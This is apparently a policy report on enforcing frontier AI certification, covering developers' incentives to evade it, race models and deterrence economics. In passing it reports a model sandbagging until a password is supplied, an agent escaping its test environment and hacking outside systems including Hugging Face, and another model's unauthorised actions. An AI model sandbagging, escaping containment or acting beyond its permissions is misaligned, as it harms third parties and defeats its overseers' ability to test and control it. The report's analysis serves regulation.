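# Enforcement of frontier AI certification: why developers might evade it, and how detection and penalties affect compliance

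## What frontier AI certification is and how it can be broken

Frontier AI certification is a form of regulation in which a developer may train, use or release a frontier model only after someone has checked that stated safety requirements are met. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, and its developer is the company that trains it. The certificate is a formal finding that the model or its developer meets the requirements. A certifier issues the certificate, and a regulator, always a public authority, enforces the rules. One agency may do both. New aircraft and medicines reach the American market this way, but no country yet runs such a scheme for frontier models from training through release.

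Developers can save time and money by skipping or faking the certification check, and the saving grows with the value of the model. Whether they comply therefore depends a good deal on how likely the regulator is to find a violation and how much the violator then loses. In this report, a violation is any breach of the rules, including an accidental one, and evasion is a violation that the developer commits deliberately and conceals.

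Public debate often confuses certification with other policies, such as transparency laws, which require developers to publish or report information. California's SB 53 is a transparency law. So would be the Senate measure described in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. A developer breaks such a law by withholding required information or by publishing something false. It can release a dangerous model without breaking the law if it has described the dangers honestly.

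Voluntary evaluation is looser still. American developers can submit models before release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the Commerce Department, but the arrangement imposes no obligations they could violate. Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that companies can walk away from it at any time.

Under liability, a court may award damages after someone suffers harm and sues. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to remedy afterwards. Under certification, a developer that releases an unapproved model has broken the rules even if the model never hurts anyone. A legislature can also combine the two policies by making the certificate a safe harbour, which protects a developer from some legal liability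 in return for meeting a standard. The developer is then allowed to release a model without a certificate but loses the protection, so it has less reason to skip the check and may be tempted to pass it dishonestly.

### A complete design

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a complete certification scheme, which no legislature has adopted. The scheme is based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving new types of aircraft, with some elements taken from drug approval. The regulator would be a new "Federal AI Administration". The scheme has five phases, each ending at a gate that the developer may not pass until the regulator has approved a document or an action.

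In the first phase, Ideation, the developer consults the regulator informally and then reports how much compute it plans to use. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform during training. Only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, must continue through certification, though the regulator may also require it for a smaller model with an unusual design. No model had reached that threshold in August 2024, but the largest have since passed it.

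Before training, the developer applies for a Training Authorization. The application describes the model's architecture and data, gives a timetable with the exact compute for each stage, lists the safety measures, and names the data centres, which must be secure enough to prevent theft of the model. The developer also predicts how capable the model will be at successive checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. A board of officials and independent experts examines these predictions with particular care, because they determine how much protection the developer must have. Developers have a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating capability means paying for needless precautions, while underestimating it risks a halt partway through training.

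During Training, which lasts months, the regulator inspects the work and compares each checkpoint with the forecast. If a model reached the state of the art a third of the way through, for example, the regulator could force a pause. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer write the documents that will govern the final test. The Certification Basis lists every requirement the finished model must meet, and the Project-Specific Certification Plan assigns experiments to each. In aviation, these requirements can be very exact. For instance, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it is 400 feet above the take-off surface. Nobody has written a comparable list for AI, and *Certified Safe* counts both writing the list and demonstrating each item on it among the hardest unsolved parts of the scheme. The lack of exact requirements is as much a problem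 for enforcement as for safety, because a regulator will struggle to prove that a developer breached a vague one.

The fourth phase is called Compliance Showing and Finding. The developer runs the experiments and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator, with full access to the model, checks these arguments and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the model passes, the developer receives a Model Deployment Card, which sets out the only conditions under which the model may legally be used, and a set of Instructions for Continued Safety. The instructions apply during the last phase, Post-Deployment, when the developer must keep re-testing the model and reporting incidents. The regulator continues its inspections and can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate.

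A licensing regime can have fewer gates. Smith describes several alternatives: a single licence before development begins, separate licences for each stage (Microsoft for the data centre, say, and OpenAI for training and then for release), or one licence at release that depends on how the developer trained the model. The choice determines which acts count as violations. If the only gate is at public release and the licence sets no conditions on earlier stages, a developer can train any model and use it in-house without breaking a rule.

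### Four kinds of violation

*Certified Safe* sorts violations of its rules into four kinds and rates how hard each would be to police. A "shallow" problem has foreseeable solutions, a "deep" one needs much more work before certification could succeed, and a "blurry" one could prove to be either shallow or deep.

Undeclared training means training a model that the rules cover without telling the regulator, usually by understating the planned compute. It evades the scheme at the first step, so none of the later checks happens. *Certified Safe* rates it a shallow problem because few data centres can handle a run of this size and the spending is hard to hide. That rating is sound only if the compute threshold still covers the dangerous models. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. As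 training becomes more efficient, a developer can build a dangerous model below the threshold while declaring everything the law requires. *Certified Safe* treats this weakening of the threshold as a deep problem, but classifies it under the regulator's resources instead of enforcement, which makes undeclared training look easier to control than it may be.

False or gamed test results undermine the evidence the certifier uses to make its decision. A developer might invent results, leave out bad ones, or arrange the tests so that the model looks safer than it is. Even a developer that believes its model is safe might do this to get approval quickly. The standard precedent is Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests. An AI regulator starts from a weaker position, because inspectors cannot watch an experiment on a model quite as they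 can watch a flight test. Researchers have also shown that a model can perform below its real ability until someone supplies a password, so even an honest tester may record a misleading result. *Certified Safe* calls the problem blurry, but the regulator can repeat experiments and build up private tests of its own.

A developer can also obtain approval properly and then drop the safeguards that came with it. During training, it might run the required evaluations less often than it promised because they cost money. After release, it might remove some safety training because the model sells better without it. *Certified Safe* also grades this violation as blurry. Inspections may catch it, and users of a public model may notice changed behaviour, but outputs vary at random, so a small change is easy to miss. This is also the violation a company could most easily commit by accident, for instance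 when a routine update switches off a filter.

The last of the four violations is using or releasing a model that nobody approved, and it is the only one that *Certified Safe* grades deep. A developer might get a certificate for one model and secretly serve customers another, or it might use an unapproved model internally. Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model it has not released, gives outsiders almost nothing to observe, and *Certified Safe* expects the temptation to be strongest when extremely valuable AI seems close. The paper offers some reassurance, because the unapproved model still has to come from somewhere and large training runs are detectable. But this doesn't help in the paper's own example, where a developer copies a model straight after a supervised training run and sets its engineers to work with it. The regulator has already seen and authorised that training,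 so there is no second run to detect.

An incident in July 2026 showed why internal use matters. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), an OpenAI agent under evaluation used two of the company's models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, to escape its test environment and break into outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. The incident violated no certification rule because none was in force, but it harmed outside companies, and a certification requirement that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent that.

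### Who could issue the certificate

A government agency is the obvious candidate to certify models. CAISI already tests them, and Sexton points out that an agency would have easier access to classified information than a private firm. But he also warns that agencies can take years to act while new models appear every few months, and that using one would concentrate power over releases in the White House. Funding is another obstacle, since CAISI has a budget of $15 million and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Smith considers the Commerce Department, the Energy Department with its national laboratories, and a wholly new agency, and finds none of the existing bodies fully suited to the job.

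Governments could instead license private firms to do the checking. American bills call them independent verification organisations. These firms might move faster and be less influenced by politics, but the developers they examine would pay them, which would give them a conflict of interest.

A developer could instead certify itself, as manufacturers of many goods do when they put the CE mark on a product for sale in Europe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that voluntary certification might help but would probably not be enough without government intervention, such as a supervisory authority able to identify and punish non-compliance, or a licensing regime. Self-certification removes the outside check before release, so enforcement depends entirely on what the regulator discovers later.

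### The position in December 2026

The United States has no certification statute, but since June 2026 the executive branch has in practice decided when some frontier models may go on sale. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes the sequence of events. An executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" in August but did not publish it.

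"De facto licensing" is a fair name for this practice, since developers have good reason to wait for permission, but it is not certification. The government has published no requirements, and it clears models without formally finding that they meet any. A developer therefore cannot know whether it is complying, though it can still displease the White House. Sexton notes that the government later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's model without saying what had changed. The practice is still growing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

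Their article also compares the three main bills in Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up an evaluation regime, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce certification in the full sense, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would help with the checks. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside AI companies.

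*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces the outline of the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal and external deployment, and models would have to meet standards set by the government. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, whereas under MONITOR the developer must wait for approval. SAFE therefore falls slightly short of certification in form, but its scope is wider because it covers the internal use that *Certified Safe* found hardest to police. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

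The FRONTIER Act is not a certification scheme. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) lists the duties in the July version: model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Sexton complained that this version did not require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model. The revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

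Other proposals from 2026 resemble certification to varying degrees. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before deployment, but would not require them to pass. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), is a design rule that would require developers to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, but not to obtain approval. Senate leaders were also negotiating a bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care, which is a liability measure, and let the government block releases, though developers could challenge a block in federal court.

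The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get approval before putting a model on the market. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025 (The Framework Newsletter, 2026), and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

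China's rules come closer to certification in form. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, a service must clear this process before it launches. The assessment focuses on the content a service produces, especially political content, and much less on catastrophic risk. It applies only to public services, so a developer that trains a frontier model and uses it only internally does not have to file.

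## What a developer gains by not complying

The gain from violation (G) is what a developer expects to earn or save by breaking a certification rule. It has four main parts. The developer can release its model earlier, spend less on tests and safeguards, sell a product that safety restrictions have not weakened, and use the model in its own research without waiting for permission. Earlier release and earlier internal use are usually worth the most, because a frontier model soon stops being the best one available.

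### The parts of the gain

The restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is one example of a delay. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June 2026, but only about 20 approved organisations got access that day, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the general launch for 9 July after the White House cleared the model, which was 13 days later than planned.

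Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI, because the June export controls took away models that its customers were already using. Those customers didn't get the models back until about the start of July. OpenAI could keep selling its older models while it waited.

Testing also costs money, but the computing cost is small. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated red-teaming, measured on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. In this kind of testing, AI models attack a system to find its weaknesses. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $1.4 million. Outside experts also attacked the model by hand, and OpenAI spent several weeks finding and fixing weaknesses. For a company that earns billions, those weeks matter much more than the cost of computing.

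Safeguards can also make a product worse for honest customers. Automatic filters check GPT-5.6's output on hacking and biology as the model produces it, and in riskier cases the system may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes block or slow legitimate work, especially in security research, where defence and attack can look alike at first. *Certified Safe* adds that many safety measures lower a model's general performance, an effect known as the alignment tax. A developer that quietly loosens its safeguards after certification avoids these problems for as long as the model stays on sale, whereas skipping a review saves time only once.

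The value of internal deployment is the hardest to see from outside, because no customer pays for it. Developers use new models to help build the next ones. If a new model lets a research team work 50% faster, a 45-day review that keeps the model from the team loses it the equivalent of about 22 days' work at its old pace. That is a sizeable part of a typical lead over rivals. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has accepted a shorter delay of this kind. It is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

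### A hypothetical developer

Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the money at stake. The company told investors that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a stock-market filing for an annualized rate of $81 billion, or $222 million a day. These figures are revenue, not profit. Dina describes Anthropic as profitable on an adjusted basis, while 24/7 Wall St. (2026) puts the quarter's operating loss at $567 million in the headline of *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year*.

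A hypothetical developer, somewhat smaller than Anthropic, earns $50 billion a year and has a new model ready for a certification review that takes 45 days. It would gain $500 million net by skipping the review. These figures are illustrative assumptions, and no real developer has published an estimate of its own gain.

In 45 days this developer takes in about $6.2 billion, more than twelve times the assumed gain. The gain is so much smaller because customers keep paying for the older models during a review, so the delay costs the developer only the extra business that the new model would have attracted. Some of the new model's sales would have replaced sales of older models, perhaps at a lower price. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 and costs half as much. Extra sales also cost money to serve, since every answer uses computing power. If the new model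 raised revenue by 20 percent, and 40 percent of that increase remained after the cost of serving it, 45 days would be worth $493 million. Savings on testing would add a little to that figure, while customers who postponed their purchases until the review ended would reduce it somewhat.

The gain would be larger for a company that is growing very fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in one quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). If all of that growth depended on new models, a 45-day delay would push the growth curve back by 45 days. Revenue would then run about 17 percent below its undelayed level, a shortfall of roughly $2.9 billion over a quarter like Anthropic's third. This is an extreme case, because existing models also attract new customers.

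Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, and EconoTimes reports that it expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages nearly $300 million a day, which the company will owe whether or not it has a new model to sell. A delay would not waste all of this money, because the company could still use the chips for older models and research.

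The gain is smaller if the developer lacks the chips to serve more customers anyway. OpenAI, for example, planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol for July but limited it to some customers at first while it added capacity. The gain is also smaller if the review is short or overlaps with tests the developer would have run anyway. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days, which at the same daily rate would be worth $144 million to the hypothetical developer.

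A rule that binds every developer reduces the business a developer loses by complying, but it also makes a lone violation more profitable. If every developer has to wait 45 days, a compliant one loses few customers, because no rival has a newer model to offer them. But if one developer breaks the rule, it is the only one with a newer model to sell.

### Harm to other people

The $500 million excludes the damage that an unreviewed model might do, because a company counts only the costs it expects to pay. If criminals use its model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss unless a court makes the developer pay for some of it. Economists call such a cost an externality.

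Suppose that skipping the review adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, four times the developer's $500 million gain, so society loses by the violation. But suppose courts could make the developer pay at most $20 billion, because some victims cannot prove their case or because the company runs out of money. The developer's expected liability is then only $200 million, so even if it estimates the risk perfectly, it still expects to gain $300 million by skipping the review.

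### The race between developers

The example so far has considered a developer deciding alone. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple model of a race to show that competition can make safety unprofitable even for a company that would itself suffer from the disaster.

Two firms compete for a large prize, B, which goes to whoever first completes W development steps. A safe firm pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. An unsafe firm moves s times faster, so it needs only W/s steps, but it has only a probability p0 of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out its winnings. Both firms also earn some income during development, but this hardly matters when the prize is large and can be won soon.

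Han and colleagues average each firm's winnings over the length of the race. Two safe firms split the prize, so each earns B/2W per step, which is counted here as one unit. Two unsafe firms also split the prize, but they finish s times sooner and each keeps its share only with probability p0, so each earns p0 × s units. An unsafe firm racing against a safe one takes the whole prize, so it earns 2 × p0 × s units and its rival gets nothing.

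| A firm's own choice | Its payoff if the rival is safe | Its payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2 × p0 × s | p0 × s |

The two firms do better together by being safe if 1 is greater than p0 × s, and in the model this is also what society prefers. How the firms behave depends on a different condition. Han and colleagues simulate a population of firms that tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. The population usually settles on the strategy that does better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Safety does better only if 1 + 0 is greater than (2 × p0 × s) + (p0 × s), so p0 × s must be below 1/3. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) later added private inspectors to the model, though the preprint shows both conditions with the inequality reversed.

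If skipping precautions makes a firm 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), society prefers safety once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but the firms settle on safety only once it exceeds 78 percent. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone. At a risk of 50 percent, for example, two safe firms earn 1 each and two unsafe firms earn 0.75 each, so both would be better off safe. But if only one firm skips precautions, it earns 1.5 and its safe rival earns nothing.

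More competitors widen the dilemma zone, because one unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones. In the same calculation with five firms, the lower threshold stays at 33 percent and the upper one rises to about 94 percent.

The "society" in the model consists of the racing firms, and a disaster destroys only the winnings of the firm that caused it, so these percentages do not estimate how much risk the public should accept. (Han and colleagues also tried spreading the loss among the racers, which did not change the result for a short race.) If each disaster also caused outsiders ten times the firm's loss, society would prefer safety at any risk above 3 percent, while the firms would still choose it only above 78 percent. Leaving out harm to outsiders also weakens the paper's warning that safety rules reduce welfare when the risk is below the lower threshold. It still holds that firms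 can race unsafely even when they would all prefer not to.

### Reasons to comply anyway

Developers will have to deal with the regulator many times, which gives them a reason to comply. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes this incentive for drug companies. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Good standing with the regulator makes approval more likely and faster.

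*Certified Safe* applies this argument to AI, where better models overtake old ones every year. A developer caught cheating might face slower, stricter and more expensive reviews of its later models and quickly fall behind. The paper therefore predicts that developers will attempt evasion only in "extraordinary circumstances". It suggests that Boeing was willing to mislead its regulator over the 737 MAX because an aircraft maker needs new approvals much less often than an AI developer does.

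The argument looks strong with the hypothetical developer's figures. If the regulator caught the developer once and then spent an extra 45 days on each of its next four models, the developer would lose $2 billion, four times what it had gained. A one-in-four chance of being caught would cancel the gain, even without a fine.

The drug industry's record is less reassuring. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An unfinished study is not necessarily a violation, but the need for future approvals evidently did not lead companies to finish most of the studies. The FDA also sees clinical trials and their results at about the same time as the company, an advantage that an AI regulator may lack. A developer will worry about its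 standing with the regulator only if it expects the regulator to notice what it does.

Some customers will pay more for a safer model, which gives a developer another reason to spend on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. An agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, so the agency will pay more for a safer model, and the developer recovers part of its safety spending through higher fees. Competition strengthens the agencies' motive, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The developer may still spend too little, because it does not receive the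 full benefit of its investment.

Tsoy's model covers small, frequent accidents but not catastrophes, which are the main reason for certifying frontier models. A travel agency has little reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. Customers may even prefer a less restricted one, as security researchers might if a filter keeps interrupting their work.

Employees may also object, and a developer would struggle to hide a large violation without many of them helping. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier developers, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the statement, including that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves. A more charitable explanation,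 based on the race model, is that people at rival firms may sincerely want everyone to slow down but fear what would happen to the firm that did so first.

Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for a common rule. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, about as long as the invented developer's review. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from new capabilities to alignment and related projects.

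Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. By contrast, Anthropic's earlier pause of several weeks followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that another leading developer had already disclosed its own pause.

The November delay is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up valuable time for safety when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that developers would comply with certification, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay, kept selling its existing models, and faced no risk that an official would refuse permission at the end. Certification also has to restrain the least cautious developer, and the conduct of a more cautious one is little evidence of how that developer would behave.

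### When one model could decide the race

The repeated-approval argument holds only if there will be later models worth approving. A developer might believe that one model would decide the competition, perhaps because it could take over the research needed to build its successors. The winner would then have little need for the regulator's goodwill, and a loser would have few future sales to protect.

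Suppose the invented developer values winning at $1 trillion. The $2 billion it would lose through slower reviews is 0.2 percent of that. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would gain by skipping the review if doing so raised its chance of winning by more than 0.2 percentage points. When rivals are only a few months apart, a 45-day lead could plausibly raise its chance by that much. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race.

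In Han and colleagues' basic model, an unsafe firm that is detected loses its income for that round. Unsafe firms still took over the population when the prize was close, even with a 50 percent chance of detection per round and a 60 percent risk of disaster. In another version, a detected firm also lost its income in every later round, much as a punished developer might lose sales through delayed approvals. The longer penalty made no difference when the prize was close, but when the prize was far away, it deterred firms as well as certain detection in every round would have.

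The model also included firms that start by acting safely and then copy their rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation when the same players meet repeatedly, but it did not change the outcome of a short race.

In all these versions, a firm that is caught can still win the final prize. If the regulator can stop the decisive model, the violator risks the trillion dollars as well as the two billion. To stop the model, the regulator would have to find the violation before the developer got what it needed from it. The regulator would have the least time and evidence if the developer used the model only internally.

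The argument about future approvals therefore holds while developers expect a long series of models, each worth a modest amount. Anthropic's delay suggests that in November 2026 at least one leading developer either still expected this or cared enough about safety to risk falling behind. The argument fails once a developer believes, even mistakenly, that the next few weeks will decide everything. Such a period would be the "extraordinary circumstances" for which *Certified Safe* makes an exception, and it is also when an unreviewed model could do the most harm.

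## When the expected penalty outweighs the gain

A developer that weighs only money complies when the loss it expects from a violation is larger than the gain. This condition comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1968) argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money elsewhere. Offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

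A violation brings the developer G. With probability p, the regulator finds the violation, proves it and punishes it, and the developer loses F. Otherwise the developer loses nothing. Compared with complying, the average result is

p × (G − F) + (1 − p) × G = G − p × F

A developer violates the rules if its gain, G, is greater than the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the probability of punishment and F is the penalty. It complies if the expected penalty is greater. G is counted as if a punished developer keeps its gain, so F must include any gain the regulator confiscates.

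The penalty that would cancel the hypothetical developer's $500 million gain from skipping a review depends on p.

| Chance that the regulator punishes the violation | Penalty must exceed | Share of the developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | 100% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 10% |
| 25% | $2 billion | 4% |
| 50% | $1 billion | 2% |
| 100% | $500 million | 1% |

The probability that a violation is penalized, p, is easy to overestimate because the violation must be discovered and proven, and the penalty must survive in court. If inspectors discover half of all violations, can prove 40 percent of those, and persuade a court to uphold the penalty in half of the proven cases, p is only 10 percent. Better evidence can raise p as much as more inspections can. A regulator that doubled the share of discovered violations it could prove would halve the penalty needed to deter violations.

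In ordinary regulation, the expected penalty can easily exceed the gain from breaking the rules. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) work through an example from India's data-protection law, which sets a maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees for failing to safeguard data. They assume that compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, that a punished company also loses 1 billion rupees from damage to its reputation, and that the chance of a breach that leads to punishment is 15 percent. The expected loss is then 525 million rupees, about five times the cost of complying, and it would exceed that cost at any chance above 2.9 percent. They conclude that the regulator should worry more about its capacity to detect violations than about the size of the fine. But the hypothetical AI developer gains more than 40 billion rupees from evasion,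 so the same fine and loss of reputation would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

A regulator will rarely know G, the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economic research, base the fine on the harm instead. If a violation does expected harm h, the fine should be h/p. In the earlier example, skipping the review does $2 billion of expected harm, so at p = 10 percent the fine would be $20 billion. That would deter every developer whose gain is below $2 billion, but a developer whose gain exceeds the harm could still profit by violating. Economists may welcome that, but a legislature that wants every model reviewed would not. The rule also requires an estimate of the harm, and for a catastrophe that has never happened, that estimate may be little more reliable than a guess at G.

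### Larger penalties in place of inspectors

Only the product of p and F matters in the basic condition, so a regulator could detect half as many violations and double the penalty without changing anyone's behaviour. Becker showed that this exchange can save money, because inspectors and courts are expensive, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing: it only moves money from the violator to the public. Suppose a regulator must spend $100 million a year to punish half of all violations but only $20 million to punish a tenth. By raising the penalty from $1 billion to $5 billion, it could save $80 million a year and deter the hypothetical developer just as well.

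If offenders care only about the average result, the cheapest policy is to cut the probability of detection, p, almost to zero and raise the penalty, F, to match. Becker thought that similar reasoning might explain the harsh punishments of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when the authorities caught few offenders. Polinsky and Shavell cap the penalty, because a fine cannot take more than the offender owns. In the simplest version of their model, the best fine always equals the offender's entire wealth. They note that many scholars find this result unrealistic and have looked for what the model leaves out.

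The basic condition leaves out the offender's attitude to risk. Someone who dislikes gambles fears a small chance of a huge loss more than a certain loss of the same average size, so severe penalties deter that person more than the condition implies. For someone who likes gambles, raising p deters more than raising F by the same percentage. An AI developer could fall into either group. Shareholders who have spread their money over many companies may care only about average outcomes, but founders who expect to fail unless they win the race have reason to gamble.

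### The limit on what a developer can pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines people and firms that are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million, so it may build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on safety after building one.

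The same limit means that no penalty will deter a developer that can pay at most A unless p is greater than G/A. For the hypothetical developer, which gains $500 million, p must exceed 2.5 percent if it can pay $20 billion, 10 percent if it can pay $5 billion, and 50 percent if it can pay $1 billion. If it can pay less than $500 million, it will violate even when punishment is certain.

A developer's stock-market value overstates A, because much of that value depends on future sales that the penalty might end. The same limit applies to withdrawing the developer's permission to operate, because the company can lose its future business only once. Polinsky and Shavell show that prison can add deterrence after a fine has taken everything the offender owns. For a company, that means punishing the managers who made the decision.

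A penalty for breaking a safety rule can work where liability for accidents fails. Suppose that precautions costing $300 million would lower the chance of a $200 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If a developer owes damages for any accident it causes but can pay only $20 billion, as in the earlier example, the precautions save it just $200 million in expected damages, so it does not take them. Now suppose that it owes nothing for an accident if it has taken the precautions. Taking them then removes the whole 2 percent risk of losing $20 billion, which saves it $400 million in expected damages, so it takes them. Shavell proves the general result for negligence, the legal rule under which only careless parties pay. Certification has the same advantage when the regulator can tell who complied, since a compliant developer owes no penalty.

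Insurance could make more money available for victims, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 took out $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A legislature can require insurance, or refuse entry to companies with too few assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that both requirements can reduce risk but may also keep out poorer companies whose activities are worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care if the insurer can observe how careful the company is, but otherwise tends to weaken it. It is therefore a poor remedy for evasion, which a developer hides from its insurer as well as from the regulator.

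### Reluctant courts and better concealment

Even if a company could pay a penalty, courts and governments may not want to impose it. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A government might also hesitate to ruin a company whose models its agencies use, and the risk of punishing an innocent developer would make it more hesitant.

Raising penalties to make up for weaker detection then works much less well. Suppose a regulator punishes half of all violations with a $1 billion penalty, so the expected penalty is $500 million. It cuts inspections until it can prove only a tenth of violations, and raises the penalty to $5 billion to compensate. If courts uphold the larger penalty in only 40 percent of proven cases, the probability of punishment, p, is 4 percent and the expected penalty falls to $200 million.

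Developers will also respond to a heavier penalty by hiding their violations better. Each percentage point off the detection probability is worth 1 percent of F to the developer. Suppose it could lower p by five points by spending $100 million on concealment. Against a $1 billion penalty this would save only $50 million, less than the concealment cost, but against a $5 billion penalty it would save $250 million. If p fell from 10 percent to 5 percent in the second case, the developer would come out $150 million ahead by violating, after paying for the concealment. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, modelled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, and concluded that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Money spent on concealment is also a waste for society.

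Severe penalties can still deter evasion. For the hypothetical developer, a $5 billion penalty is five times as strong a deterrent as a $1 billion one, as long as the developer can pay, courts will impose the penalty, and concealment is difficult. But when the probability of detection, p, is small, the regulator depends on all three conditions, and it has the least control over how difficult concealment is.

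### Violations that continue

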